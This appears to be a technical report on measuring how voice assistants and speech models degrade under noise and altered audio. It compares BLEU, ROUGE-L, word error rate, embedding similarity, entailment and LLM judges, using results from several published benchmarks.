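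Smoothing deals with the zeros in BLEU. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares several methods. One common method treats the first precision with no matches as if it had half a match, the next as if it had a quarter, and so on. Another adds one to the matches and to the total for every sequence of two words or more, which raises the contradiction's score along with the paraphrase's. A short answer such as "Yes, you can" has no four-word sequences, so its BLEU-4 is 0 unless the software uses only the sequence lengths that exist in the response. With that option, known as effective order, it scores 0.26, and all of the loss comes from the brevity penalty.

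BLEU works better on a whole test set than on single responses. The guide describes it as really defined only at that level, because single sentences so often score zero. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the matches and totals across all responses before computing the precisions, and applies one brevity penalty based on the summed lengths. The result isn't the average of the per-response scores, so it doesn't show which responses got worse under noise. If noise makes a model give no answer to some requests and ramble on others, the total length may hardly change, and the brevity penalty may not reflect the missing answers.

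Adding references usually raises the score of a correct paraphrase more than that of a contradiction. BLEU allows a match with any reference, and ROUGE as Lin defined it uses the highest score against any single reference, although some programs average the scores. In the example, a well-chosen second reference raises the paraphrase's ROUGE-L from 0.15 to 0.71, which only equals the contradiction's score.

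ROUGE-L also has its own settings. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) tested several configurations on a simple summarisation method that copies the first three sentences of a news article. The score changes below are in points on a scale of 0 to 100. For comparison, the top five models on the same dataset differed by 0.53 points on average.

| Change from the standard configuration | Change in ROUGE-L |
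|---|---|
| Reduce words to their stems ("walking" to "walk") | +1.31 |
| Remove very common words | −0.99 |
| Treat the whole text as one sentence | −11.17 |
| Split sentences at full stops only | −3.44 |
| Report $F_{1.2}$ instead of $F_1$ | +1.21 |
| Report recall instead of $F_1$ | +9.92 |

Sentence splitting has a large effect because the original program finds common subsequences sentence by sentence and combines them, while treating the text as one long sentence also requires the sentences to come in the same order. The $F_{1.2}$ variant, which favours recall, entered the literature through an apparent misunderstanding of two command-line options, and Grusky reports that nearly every paper on caption generation now uses it by accident. Recall alone would give the response about the glass of water a score of 1.00.

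Grusky also compared 17 widely used ROUGE packages with the original program, and all but one produced scoring errors. The plain ROUGE-L option in the Python package rouge-score differed from the original on 97% of individual outputs. Its rougeLsum option matched on all of them without stemming but differed on 19% with it. The outputs were multi-sentence summaries, so errors from sentence splitting shouldn't affect one-sentence answers, but they can affect the scores of longer responses, such as a paragraph of instructions from a voice assistant. Only 5% of the 2,834 papers Grusky reviewed listed the ROUGE parameters.

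Response length affects all three scores and depends partly on the prompt, which may include an instruction such as "answer in one sentence". Noise can also change the length, for instance if the model adds apologies or hedges, so it's worth reporting the average number of words per response in each condition next to the scores.

### Where counting words is a sound choice

Word error rate suits transcription. Xu, Wu and Yu (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Automated Audio Captioning*, note that speech recognition has an explicit alignment in time between sounds and words, whereas a free description of a recording does not. A spoken answer also has no such alignment with the question. In a robustness test, word error rate is therefore the right measure for a recogniser inside a cascade, or for a direct model's transcription of the request.

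Translation allows more variety, but a translator still has to render one given sentence, and standard test sets come with professional reference translations. Even so, good systems score far below 100. *Representation Purification for End-to-End Speech Translation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a system that averaged 28.8 BLEU from English into eight languages. That score alone is weak evidence of whether the translations are good. BLEU is more useful for comparing versions of one system on the same sentences. When the researchers removed parts of their training method step by step, BLEU fell from 26.9 to 25.7. A character-based score and COMET, a neural network trained to rate translations, ranked the six versions in the same order as BLEU, except that two versions tied on BLEU.

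The same paper contains an early example of BLEU in a perturbation test. The researchers used voice conversion to give English recordings the voice of another speaker while keeping the words, then translated the original and the converted audio into German with an existing model, XSTNet. They measured how far the conversion had moved the model's internal vectors:

$$G = \lVert \mathrm{Avg}(f(s)) - \mathrm{Avg}(f(\tilde{s})) \rVert_2$$

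Here $f(s)$ is the sequence of vectors that the model's text encoder produces for the original recording, $\tilde{s}$ is the converted recording, and the average runs over time. They sorted the sentences by $G$ into five groups of equal size. Groups with higher $G$ had lower BLEU scores on converted audio and a wider gap between their scores on converted and original audio. The design is sound because each group's two scores use the same sentences and references, but voice conversion can also blur words. The recordings whose vectors changed most may be the ones with damaged words, in which case the model was reacting to lost content as well as to a new voice. Transcribing the converted audio would help separate the two effects.

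Zhang and colleagues reported their SacreBLEU settings string, which includes `nrefs:1 | case:mixed | eff:no | tok:13a | smooth:exp | version:2.0.0`. These settings mean one reference, case-sensitive scoring, no effective order, the standard 13a tokeniser, exponential smoothing and SacreBLEU version 2.0.0. Reports of BLEU scores should include this string.

A more recent test of translation under noise dropped BLEU altogether. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, compared 22 systems in a range of difficult conditions, and for the noise test they added babble or ambient sound to recordings in seven languages. They scored the output with neural networks that estimate a translation's quality from the source text alone, because most speech benchmarks lack reference translations and because recent research has cast doubt on automatic scores that depend on references.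 They gave the worst possible score to any output in the wrong language, and computed the effect of noise as

$$\Delta_{\text{noise}} = 100\cdot\frac{Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{noisy}}}{Q_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $Q$ is the quality score. This percentage is easy to compare across systems, but it needs the clean score beside it. A fall from 90 to 81 is a 10% loss and a fall from 50 to 41 is an 18% loss, though both systems lost nine points.

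Source-aware metrics need the source in written form. If nobody has transcribed the speech, the evaluator can use a recogniser's transcript or machine-translate the reference translation back into the source language. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) reports that the recogniser's transcript is the better choice when its word error rate is below about 20%, and the back-translation is better above that. In a noise test, the transcript should come from the clean recording. Otherwise the noise degrades both the source text and the translation, and the score can't separate the two effects.

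BLEU is still used for speech output. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark of expressive speech-to-speech translation, transcribes the translated speech with a recogniser and computes corpus-level BLEU with SacreBLEU. It also reports COMET and a related neural score.

String comparison also works well for answers in a fixed format, provided the evaluator compares the whole answer and gives no partial credit. Changing "The total is 42 dollars" to "The total is 43 dollars" gives a word error rate of only 0.20 and a ROUGE-L of 0.80, so it's better to extract the number and check whether it is right. For names and technical terms, Papi and colleagues counted how many from the reference translation appeared in the output with exactly the same spelling. This reliably catches wrong names but also rejects accepted alternative spellings.

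Word overlap can also detect whether altering the audio changed the response at all. This works if the model always gives identical text for identical audio. Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee this, so the evaluator should first confirm that repeated clean runs match exactly. Any difference between the clean and perturbed responses is then an effect of the altered audio. A string equality test is enough to detect a difference, and word error rate also measures how many words changed.

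The same test saves work even when the model isn't fully deterministic. If the clean and perturbed responses to a request match word for word, any check of their meaning should give the same result for both, so the evaluator needs to run the slower checks only on pairs that differ.

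## Where word-overlap scores gave the wrong picture

In the example about taking a tablet with food, a contradiction scored higher than a correct paraphrase. Real models have produced similar results. Two benchmarks from 2024 scored the same responses by both word overlap and quality, and in each, a model that scored badly on overlap scored well on quality.

### A model that repeated the question

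In *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested six models on altered speech. They had a synthetic voice read 360 short English utterances from television dialogue and a public speech collection. These clean readings and their altered versions total 1,680 recordings.

In some altered versions, the voice read the sentence with the opposite emotion. In others, Yang and colleagues added music with an opposing mood, noise (natural, industrial or human), or a loud tone outside human hearing (15 Hz or 22 kHz). They adjusted the noise so that the voice stayed clear, but they don't state an SNR. Another alteration changed the words, for instance from "suggestions" to "recommendations", so it tests sensitivity to wording rather than sound.

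They evaluated the responses in three ways, using only text. First, they compared each response to perturbed audio with the response to the clean audio, using word error rate, ROUGE-L and cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are once they are converted to vectors. Second, GPT-4o, as an LLM judge, scored the responses from 1 to 5 on coherence (how well a response answers the request) and other criteria. Third, five university students rated coherence on the same scale.

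The table shows the lowest and highest average scores across the eight alterations. The LLM judge assigned the coherence scores. All six models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are useful for understanding the metrics but not as a guide to current products.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity | Coherence, clean | Coherence, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 0.54–0.74 | 0.60–0.78 | 2.13 | 1.48–2.14 |
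| LLama-Omni | 0.36–0.75 | 0.45–0.79 | 3.50 | 2.72–3.31 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32–0.54 | 0.45–0.65 | 3.46 | 2.31–3.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17–0.25 | 0.27–0.39 | 4.45 | 2.57–4.43 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.17–0.24 | 0.25–0.35 | 3.58 | 2.42–3.32 |
| SpeechGPT | 0.10–0.20 | 0.13–0.26 | 2.39 | 1.23–1.86 |

On average ROUGE-L across the alterations, SALMONN comes first and GPT-4o fourth. On average coherence, GPT-4o comes first and SALMONN fifth.

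In one of the paper's examples, the user says, "It just doesn't matter how I feel." SALMONN repeated the sentence both for the clean recording and for the one with the 22 kHz tone. Those two responses have a ROUGE-L of 1, but neither helps the speaker. When "simply" replaced "just" in the request, SALMONN repeated the new wording, which still gives a ROUGE-L of 0.86. GPT-4o answered the clean recording with "It sounds like you're feeling a bit overwhelmed" and the reworded one with "Oh, but it does matter! How you feel is important". Both are reasonable replies, but the parts the paper prints share only the word "it". Yang and colleagues point out that SALMONN was not trained on any task designed for generating replies, so it sometimes transcribed the audio, described it or speculated about the speaker's emotions.

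Cosine similarity was misleading in the same way and, on average, ranked the six models in the same order as ROUGE-L. Yang and colleagues don't specify how they produced the vectors. If they used word counts, the two scores would agree almost automatically. But even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would give SALMONN the highest score for producing the same useless sentence twice.

The students' ratings support the judge's scores. This check was needed because the judge, GPT-4o, was also grading its own responses. The students gave SALMONN 2.04 on clean audio and between 1.55 and 2.25 on the four types of altered audio. They gave GPT-4o 4.33 on clean audio and between 3.08 and 4.12 on altered audio. GPT-4o scored highest on every type of alteration except inaudible tones, where LLama-Omni was slightly ahead with 3.15. GPT-4o doesn't seem to have inflated its own scores much, since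 the scores it gave its own responses for noise and inaudible tones were on average lower than the students'. The paper doesn't report how well the students agreed.

The judge also scored how closely each perturbed response matched the clean one, which is nearer to what ROUGE-L measures. SALMONN scored between 1.55 and 2.20, and GPT-4o between 2.15 and 3.61. These scores are hard to interpret because, if the clean response got the lowest coherence score, the rules required all the other scores for that item to be 1 as well. A word-for-word repetition of a useless response would therefore get 1 for similarity. The rule can also lower the coherence scores on altered audio, because a good response gets a 1 if the clean one was useless.

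Some of Yang and colleagues' conclusions conflict with their reported scores. They write that GPT-4o was robust to small changes of wording on most metrics, including ROUGE-L and cosine similarity. But GPT-4o's ROUGE-L on the reworded requests was 0.25, below the 0.38 of Qwen2-Audio, which they call more vulnerable. They also describe SALMONN as significantly vulnerable to inaudible tones in one passage and minimally affected by them in another. The fall in its coherence from 2.13 to 1.56 and 1.82 could support the first description, and its ROUGE-L of 0.58 and 0.74 could support the second.

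### How good the answer was, and how much it got worse

One possible defense of ROUGE-L is that a robustness test measures steadiness, and SALMONN may have been a poor but steady assistant. The coherence scores give this some support. Under natural noise, such as wind and bird calls, GPT-4o's score fell by 1.88 points, from 4.45 to 2.57, while SALMONN's fell by only 0.65, from 2.13 to 1.48.

SALMONN had much less to lose, however, because the scale starts at 1. As a share of what each model could have lost, the falls are

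$$\frac{4.45-2.57}{4.45-1} = 0.54 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2.13-1.48}{2.13-1} = 0.58$$

for GPT-4o and SALMONN. So GPT-4o gave better answers under noise, SALMONN lost fewer points, and the two lost about the same share. The students' ratings, which combine the three kinds of noise, favour SALMONN more clearly on this question. GPT-4o lost 1.06 points and SALMONN only 0.06. Neither comparison is strictly paired, since the clean average covers all 360 recordings and each kind of noise covers 120.

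For SALMONN, ROUGE-L was a poor guide to how good the answers were in noise, which matters when choosing an assistant for a noisy kitchen, and to how much the noise degraded them, which matters when deciding whether to add noise suppression. SALMONN's ROUGE-L under natural noise was 0.68, the second highest of the eight alterations, but its coherence was the lowest of the eight.

ROUGE-L tracked judged coherence better for some other models. The table gives the correlation between the two across the eight alterations, calculated for this report from the paper's averages.

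| Model | Correlation of ROUGE-L with coherence |
|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.59 |
| LLama-Omni | 0.25 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | −0.04 |
| SALMONN | −0.13 |

These correlations are rough because there are only eight points per model. They suggest that overlap with the clean response can track the damage in one model but not in another, and an evaluator can't tell which case applies from the overlap scores alone.

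### A low score under a tone nobody can hear

GPT-4o's ROUGE-L was 0.17 when the recording contained the 22 kHz tone, which people can't hear. The low score may be due to random decoding, which can make GPT-4o word its answer differently each time. Yang and colleagues don't report a repeat baseline, which would have shown how much of the change came from random decoding. Their appendix lists each model's components and prompt but no temperature or other decoding settings.

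Random variation is a good explanation for another of GPT-4o's low scores. With music of an opposing mood, its ROUGE-L was 0.25, but its coherence was 4.43, almost the same as on clean audio. The answers were worded differently but were about as good as before.

It can't be the whole explanation for the tone, because GPT-4o's coherence fell to 2.70. Something about these recordings changed how the models behaved. In the paper's example, GPT-4o apologised that it couldn't identify speakers from a voice sample, and Gemini asked the user what the speaker had said.

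The cause may not have been ultrasound. A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sample rate, so a 22 kHz tone needs more than 44,000 samples per second. If software writes the tone into a file with a lower rate, or converts the file to a lower rate without filtering it first, the tone reappears at a lower frequency. At 16,000 samples per second, it would appear at 6 kHz, which people can hear. A loud tone can also push the combined signal past the largest value the file can store, which distorts the speech. Yang and colleagues deliberately made the tones loud and did not report the sample rate.

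The four models that aren't from Google or OpenAI all had their highest ROUGE-L with this tone, including 0.74 for SALMONN and 0.75 for LLama-Omni. Both use the speech encoder Whisper, which works at 16,000 samples per second, so properly converting the audio to that rate would have removed the tone before it reached the model. If that happened, the test was close to playing the clean recording twice, and 0.75 is a rough estimate of LLama-Omni's repeat baseline. Evaluators who use inaudible sounds should convert the file to the model's sample rate, look at its spectrum and listen to it.

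### Agreement with human ratings

*SD-Eval* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well several metrics agree with human ratings. The benchmark has 7,303 spoken utterances that differ in emotion, accent, speaker age or background sound. GPT-4o wrote five reference answers for each. For 200 of the utterances, at least three people rated each response from three models that Ao and colleagues had built.

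The table shows Spearman correlations between each metric and the human ratings. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. BERTScore compares texts using vectors for their individual words.

| Metric | All | Emotion | Accent | Age | Background sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.197 | 0.316 | 0.169 |
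| ROUGE-L | 0.258 | 0.203 | 0.263 | 0.318 | 0.216 |
| BERTScore | 0.291 | 0.378 | 0.252 | 0.321 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2 as judge | 0.474 | 0.618 | 0.198 | 0.347 | 0.449 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.613 | 0.731 | 0.659 | 0.474 | 0.577 |

BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L ranked responses in an order only weakly related to human preferences. GPT-4o did much better as a judge, although it may have had an advantage if the models had learned the style of the GPT models that supplied their training answers. Two other judges, Yi-1.5 and Gemma, each reached 0.492 overall, so the advantage over word overlap doesn't depend on GPT-4o. Ao and colleagues conclude that all the LLM judges correlated better with human judgments than the other metrics did, but on accents Qwen2 did worse than ROUGE-L.

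Earlier work on written conversation found about the same level of agreement. In *SLIDE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three people rate 1,800 responses from three dialogue datasets, and ROUGE-L scores had Spearman correlations of 0.24 to 0.27 with those ratings.

Ao and colleagues also tested existing models, including Qwen2-Audio in voice-chat mode, where it converses with the user, and in audio-analysis mode, where it follows an instruction about the recording. METEOR is a word-overlap score that gives more weight to recall, so it penalises extra words less. The judge's scale runs from 1 to 10, and the other scores are out of 100. The results on speech with background sounds were as follows.

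| Model | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 2.87 | 16.53 | 21.37 | 3.56 |
| Qwen-Audio | 2.37 | 16.83 | 17.50 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2-Audio, audio analysis | 2.97 | 16.32 | 19.84 | 3.50 |
| Qwen2-Audio, voice chat | 2.06 | 12.35 | 23.40 | 5.30 |

Voice-chat mode had the lowest BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L scores of these models, but all four LLM judges put it first. Its high METEOR score suggests that it gave longer answers, which included more of the reference answer's words along with many others. No people rated these four sets of responses, so the only evidence that voice-chat mode was better comes from the LLM judges.

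BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L ranked the three models that people rated in the same order as the average human ratings in all four parts of the benchmark. That isn't surprising, because Ao and colleagues trained all three on answers written by GPT models, and GPT-4o also wrote the references. When the writing styles are similar, differences in overlap are more likely to reflect content. The same may be true when a robustness test compares two versions of one model, but it won't be when the test compares unrelated products.

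The correlations in *SD-Eval* show how well a metric identifies good responses, but not how well it identifies responses that noise has damaged, because the paper doesn't compare clean and altered versions of the same recording.

### One wrong word in a long response

Word-overlap scores weight every word equally, so a decisive word counts for less in a longer response. If a response of $N$ words differs from the reference text by one substituted word, its word error rate is $1/N$ and its ROUGE-L is $(N-1)/N$. A 100-word answer with one wrong digit in a phone number therefore still scores 0.99 on ROUGE-L, even though the user would dial the wrong number.

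Speech recognisers with similar word error rates can differ in how many critical values they preserve. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test with 300 recordings of workplace speech that contain 1,482 such values, including phone numbers, file paths and command options. Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%, so they lost about 188 and 314 values respectively. An LLM judge decided whether each value could be recovered from the transcript, and gave credit for values that were spelled out unambiguously.

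Those figures are for transcripts, not responses, and Zhong and Bezzam don't describe deliberately altering the audio. The company that built the benchmark also co-wrote the article. Still, if a cascade passes a wrong account number to its language model, the response will probably be wrong too, even if the word error rate is very low.

Noise can make such errors harder to spot. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant that helps people recall personal information, found that noise made the recogniser substitute words but rarely drop them. The transcript looks plausible and has about the right length, so a check for short or empty transcripts won't find the problem.

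Some tasks require a system to get several decisive facts right. In *DecisionTraceBench*, Du, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked systems to reconstruct the decisions in recorded financial conversations, including who made each one and in what order. The best system found the correct final value for 166 of 266 items, but for 85 of those, the record leading up to that value was incomplete or wrong. A summary that gave the right loan amount but named the wrong approver would share most of its words with the correct summary. Du and colleagues also altered the audio, and concluded that overall transcription error rates did not adequately indicate whether a system had recovered the complete record.

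### Stock phrases

Voice assistants tend to open and close their answers with the same polite phrases, and those phrases count as matching words. Suppose a user asks when a flight leaves, and the clean response is "Sure, I can help with that. Your flight leaves at nine." Under noise, the model misrecognizes the request and outputs "Sure, I can help with that. Your parcel arrives on Monday." Seven of the eleven words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 0.64. Without the opening sentence, it would be 0.20. The correct response "It departs at 9" scores only 0.13 against the full clean response.

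The same thing can happen with ordinary phrases from the conversation. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, one person asks who will look after a pet, and the reference answer is "We both will look after it." People rated the response "Will you look after me once I get old?" 2 out of 5, but its ROUGE-L is 0.40 because it shares "will look after" with the reference. In another conversation, about the Dragon Boat Festival, the reference is "Oh! That is great." People rated "I did not hear about that" 4.70, but its ROUGE-L is only 0.20.

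Removing the assistant's standard opening and closing sentences before scoring helps with the first kind of error. The evaluator has to remove them the same way from every response and count apologies and refusals separately, because these can look like stock phrases but often show that the model didn't understand.

### Scores near the floor, and misleading averages

Word-overlap scores cluster near the bottom of the scale when most correct responses share few words with the reference text. In *SD-Eval*, the BLEU-4 scores of the four sets of responses to speech with background sounds differ by less than one point out of 100. Differences that small could come from response length or a few chance four-word matches.

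Low word-overlap scores can still carry some information. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o's ROUGE-L ranged only from 0.17 to 0.25, yet it correlated well with coherence. But a difference of 0.08 in ROUGE-L went with a difference of well over a point on the five-point coherence scale, so someone who looked only at ROUGE-L could easily mistake a serious loss of quality for a small one.

An average near the top of the scale can be just as misleading. Suppose noise leaves 980 of 1,000 ten-word responses unchanged and reverses the meaning of the other 20 by changing one word in each. Those 20 each have a ROUGE-L of 0.90, and the average is 0.998. If the responses are about medicine doses, a 2% failure rate is unacceptable. Reading the lowest-scoring responses won't necessarily find such failures, because a harmless rewording often scores below 0.90. If a model rewords its answers freely,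 the failures could be among its highest-scoring responses.

Averages can also combine two different kinds of behaviour. When Yang and colleagues changed the emotion in the voice, SALMONN's responses had an average word error rate of 1.31 against its clean responses, which suggests they were almost completely different, but an average ROUGE-L of 0.61, which suggests they were fairly similar. Both averages are possible if SALMONN usually repeated its clean response and occasionally gave a much longer one. In the paper's example, it replaced its seven-word repetition of the request with a description of the speaker's frustration, which alone gives a word error rate above 2. A histogram of the individual scores would show this pattern.

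### Overlap and behaviour on the same altered speech

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to report both word overlap and a behavioural check for the same responses to altered speech. Zhong and colleagues did, and found good agreement between the two. Besides the single-turn test with people talking in the background, they ran a multi-turn test. The table gives BLEU, embedding similarity to the reference answer (how close the two texts are as vectors from a neural network), and the share of requests the model answered within 1.5 seconds.

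| Version of the model | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Answered in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean speech | 1.13 | 0.22 | 13.9% |
| Trained with noisy data | 9.64 | 0.47 | 69.2% |
| With added suppression of other voices | 13.76 | 0.58 | 91.0% |

All three measures rank the versions in the same order, and they agreed again when Zhong and colleagues added background noise. These are versions of a single model, and word overlap is most likely to work in that kind of comparison. As in the single-turn test, missing or late replies may also explain much of the result. None of the three measures shows whether the answers that arrived were correct.

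*AudioTrust* (2025), a benchmark of the trustworthiness of audio models, gives some reason for caution about relying on one measure. Ultravox and GPT-4o mini Audio had respectable robustness scores in one experiment and much lower ones in another. *AudioTrust* suggests that the metric or the test items could explain the difference, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the metric.

Li and colleagues found that some models answered factual questions more accurately under certain acoustic conditions than on clean audio. Some of those gains may be due to chance, but comparing each response with the one given on clean audio would count even real gains as damage.

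Better transcripts don't guarantee better answers either. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) describes how the developers of a voice advice service for farmers improved its transcripts of very noisy recordings. In a small pilot, a judge who didn't know which transcript each answer came from showed no change in preference. The developers attribute this to both transcripts being wrong, in different ways, on the hardest recordings.

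Comparing texts also doesn't measure timing, so a reply that interrupts the user or arrives after the user has given up can still match the reference answer word for word. In *EVA-Bench*, turn-taking (whether the agent speaks and stops at the right moments) was the measure most sensitive to accents and noise, and got significantly worse in 81% of measurements.

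## Scoring meaning with embeddings, entailment and judges

"Yes, you can take it with food" and "Sure, have it alongside a meal" share one word and give the same advice. To credit the paraphrase, an evaluator can compare the two texts as embedding vectors, test whether each follows from the other, or have a language model grade them. All three handle paraphrases better than word overlap does, but embedding similarity often misses the same contradictions.

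### Sentence vectors and cosine similarity

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its training brings texts with related content close together. The evaluator embeds both responses and computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

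The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The network produces one vector per token, and the software combines these into a single vector, usually by averaging them or keeping only the last. In *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter, using French data in which people had chosen the better of two automatic transcripts. They counted how often each metric ranked the same transcript higher. The table covers the items on which all the annotators agreed, and guessing would score 50%.

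| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Word error rate | 63% |
| Character error rate | 77% |
| Cosine, Qwen3.5-27B, last token | 59% |
| Cosine, Qwen3.5-27B, average of tokens | 77% |
| Cosine, Sentence-CamemBERT-Large, average of tokens | 90% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to pick the better transcript | 94% |

A strong language model doesn't necessarily produce good embeddings. Qwen3.5-35B agreed with people 92% of the time when it picked the better transcript directly, but only 68% of the time when its embeddings were used to pick. Transcripts have one correct wording, so every method would probably score lower on free-form answers.

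### BERTScore

A single vector per text can bury a decisive word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare texts token by token instead. A network gives each token a vector that depends on its context, so "light" has different vectors in "turn on the light" and "a light meal". The software matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. If the reference text has $n$ tokens, the response has $m$, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between reference token $i$ and response token $j$, then

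$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The next table shows invented similarities between "take it with food" (rows) and "have it alongside a meal" (columns).

| | have | it | alongside | a | meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | **0.8** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| it | 0.4 | **0.9** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
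| with | 0.4 | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| food | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.8** |

Recall is the average of the highest value in each row, (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4 = 0.80. Precision is the average of the highest value in each column, which is 0.72 because the word "a" has no good match. $F$ is 0.76. The ROUGE-L score for the same pair would be 0.22.

### High scores for unrelated and opposite answers

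Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but real BERTScore values fall in a much narrower band, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may come from the geometry of the learned vectors. Two unrelated but fluent sentences can therefore get a high raw score. To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from the web, a million pairs per language and network, and took the average score $b$ as the floor. They then rescale each score:

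$$\hat{F} = \frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

If the floor is 0.85, rescaling turns a raw score of 0.92 into 0.47 without changing the ranking of responses. An assistant's answers to different requests probably have a higher floor than random web sentences, so that floor is worth measuring too.

Negation is a harder problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that cosine similarity mainly reflects topic, which "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share. BERTScore also gives a contradiction credit for every word it repeats. If the five words shared by "Yes, you can take it with food" and "No, you cannot take it with food" scored 1, and the pairs yes–no and can–cannot scored 0.8, the contradiction would score 0.94, well above the paraphrase. BERTScore's option to give more weight to words that are rare in the reference texts may help with names, but it is likely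 to make negation count for even less, because "not" is common.

In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), every model tested gave negated sentences and sentences with antonyms higher average similarity than pairs that experts had rated as close in meaning, though the set of sentences was too small for a useful significance test. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier studies in which BERTScore and similar metrics also gave negated sentences high scores.

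An evaluator can calibrate an embedding model on known cases. For each of about 50 clean responses, the evaluator writes a paraphrase and a contradiction, adds an answer to a different request, and scores all three against the original. If the paraphrase outscores the contradiction only about half the time, no cutoff will separate them, and the score is useful only for detecting a change of topic. If the paraphrase nearly always scores higher, the evaluator can choose a cutoff on half of the requests and test it on the rest. Both the paraphrases and the contradictions should include some one-word changes and some complete rewordings. Otherwise the calibration may measure only how many words the texts share.

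### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be too), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. "She bought a red car" entails "She bought a car", but the reverse is neutral. Running the model in both directions therefore gives more information than a single similarity score.

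The table compares several responses with "Yes, you can take it with food". The labels are the ones a careful reader would choose.

| Perturbed response | Clean to perturbed | Perturbed to clean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, have it alongside a meal. | Entails | Entails | Equivalent |
| No, you cannot take it with food. | Contradicts | Contradicts | Contradiction |
| Yes, you can. | Entails | Neutral | Lost content |
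| Yes, you can take it with food, and a glass of water may help too. | Neutral | Entails | Added content |
| Sorry, could you repeat that? | Neutral | Neutral | Different content |

"Yes, you can" loses content only if the entailment model is given the answers without the question. If "Can I take this tablet with food?" precedes both answers, they are equivalent. A strict model might also label the meal response neutral, since a meal is more specific than food. Rewriting each answer as a full statement, such as "The user can take the tablet with food", reduces both problems but can introduce errors.

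Entailment also needs a repeat baseline. If the entailment model labels 6% of pairs of clean responses as contradictions, a rate of 7% between clean and noisy responses is weak evidence of damage. The evaluator should also check entailment against the reference answer when there is one.

Long responses are difficult because one label has to cover everything. If nine sentences agree and the tenth gives the wrong dose, the model may return "neutral" or even "entails". Many entailment models were also trained on pairs of single sentences and limit the length of their input. The usual remedy is to split each response into claims and test each claim against the whole of the other response. However, splitting can detach a claim from its condition. If "If you have kidney disease, don't take it" is shortened to "don't take it", it contradicts the clean response. Testing more claims also produces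 more false alarms. If the model wrongly reports a contradiction for 3% of claims, and the errors are independent, a response with ten claims has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm ($1-0.97^{10}$).

### Grades, choices and requirement lists

An LLM judge can base its verdict on the question, the reference answer and common knowledge together. The evaluator has to decide what form that verdict takes.

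| Form of verdict | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grade from 1 to 5 | Open-ended requests without a single right answer | The line between a 3 and a 4 is vague, so mild damage may not change the grade |
| Choice between two responses | Small differences in quality | Two bad responses can tie, and the result gives no absolute level |
| List of yes/no requirements | Facts, instructions and safety conditions | Someone has to write the list, and the judge ignores faults that aren't on it |

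In a robustness test, a pairwise judge can compare the clean and perturbed responses to the same request. If noise has no effect, the clean response should win about half the time, counting ties as half a win. For the tablet question, a requirement list might include two items: the response permits taking the tablet with food, and it gives no conflicting instruction. The contradictory response fails both, even if it shares many words with a good answer.

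*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) uses requirement lists to score the last reply in 452 spoken conversations. It reports both the share of requirements that a model met and the share of replies that met every requirement on their list. An evaluator who looks only at the second score can miss most of a loss in quality. When Kimi-Audio answered in speech instead of text, the share of perfect replies fell only from 13.72% to 10.40%, but the share of requirements met fell from 48.36% to 22.08%.

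A sound grading instruction for perturbed responses contains:

- the request as the user spoke it, taken from a correct transcript, with any earlier turns of the conversation
- the reference answer or the requirements, with a note that other wordings are acceptable
- the response, with a note to ignore punctuation and spelling variants if a speech recogniser transcribed it
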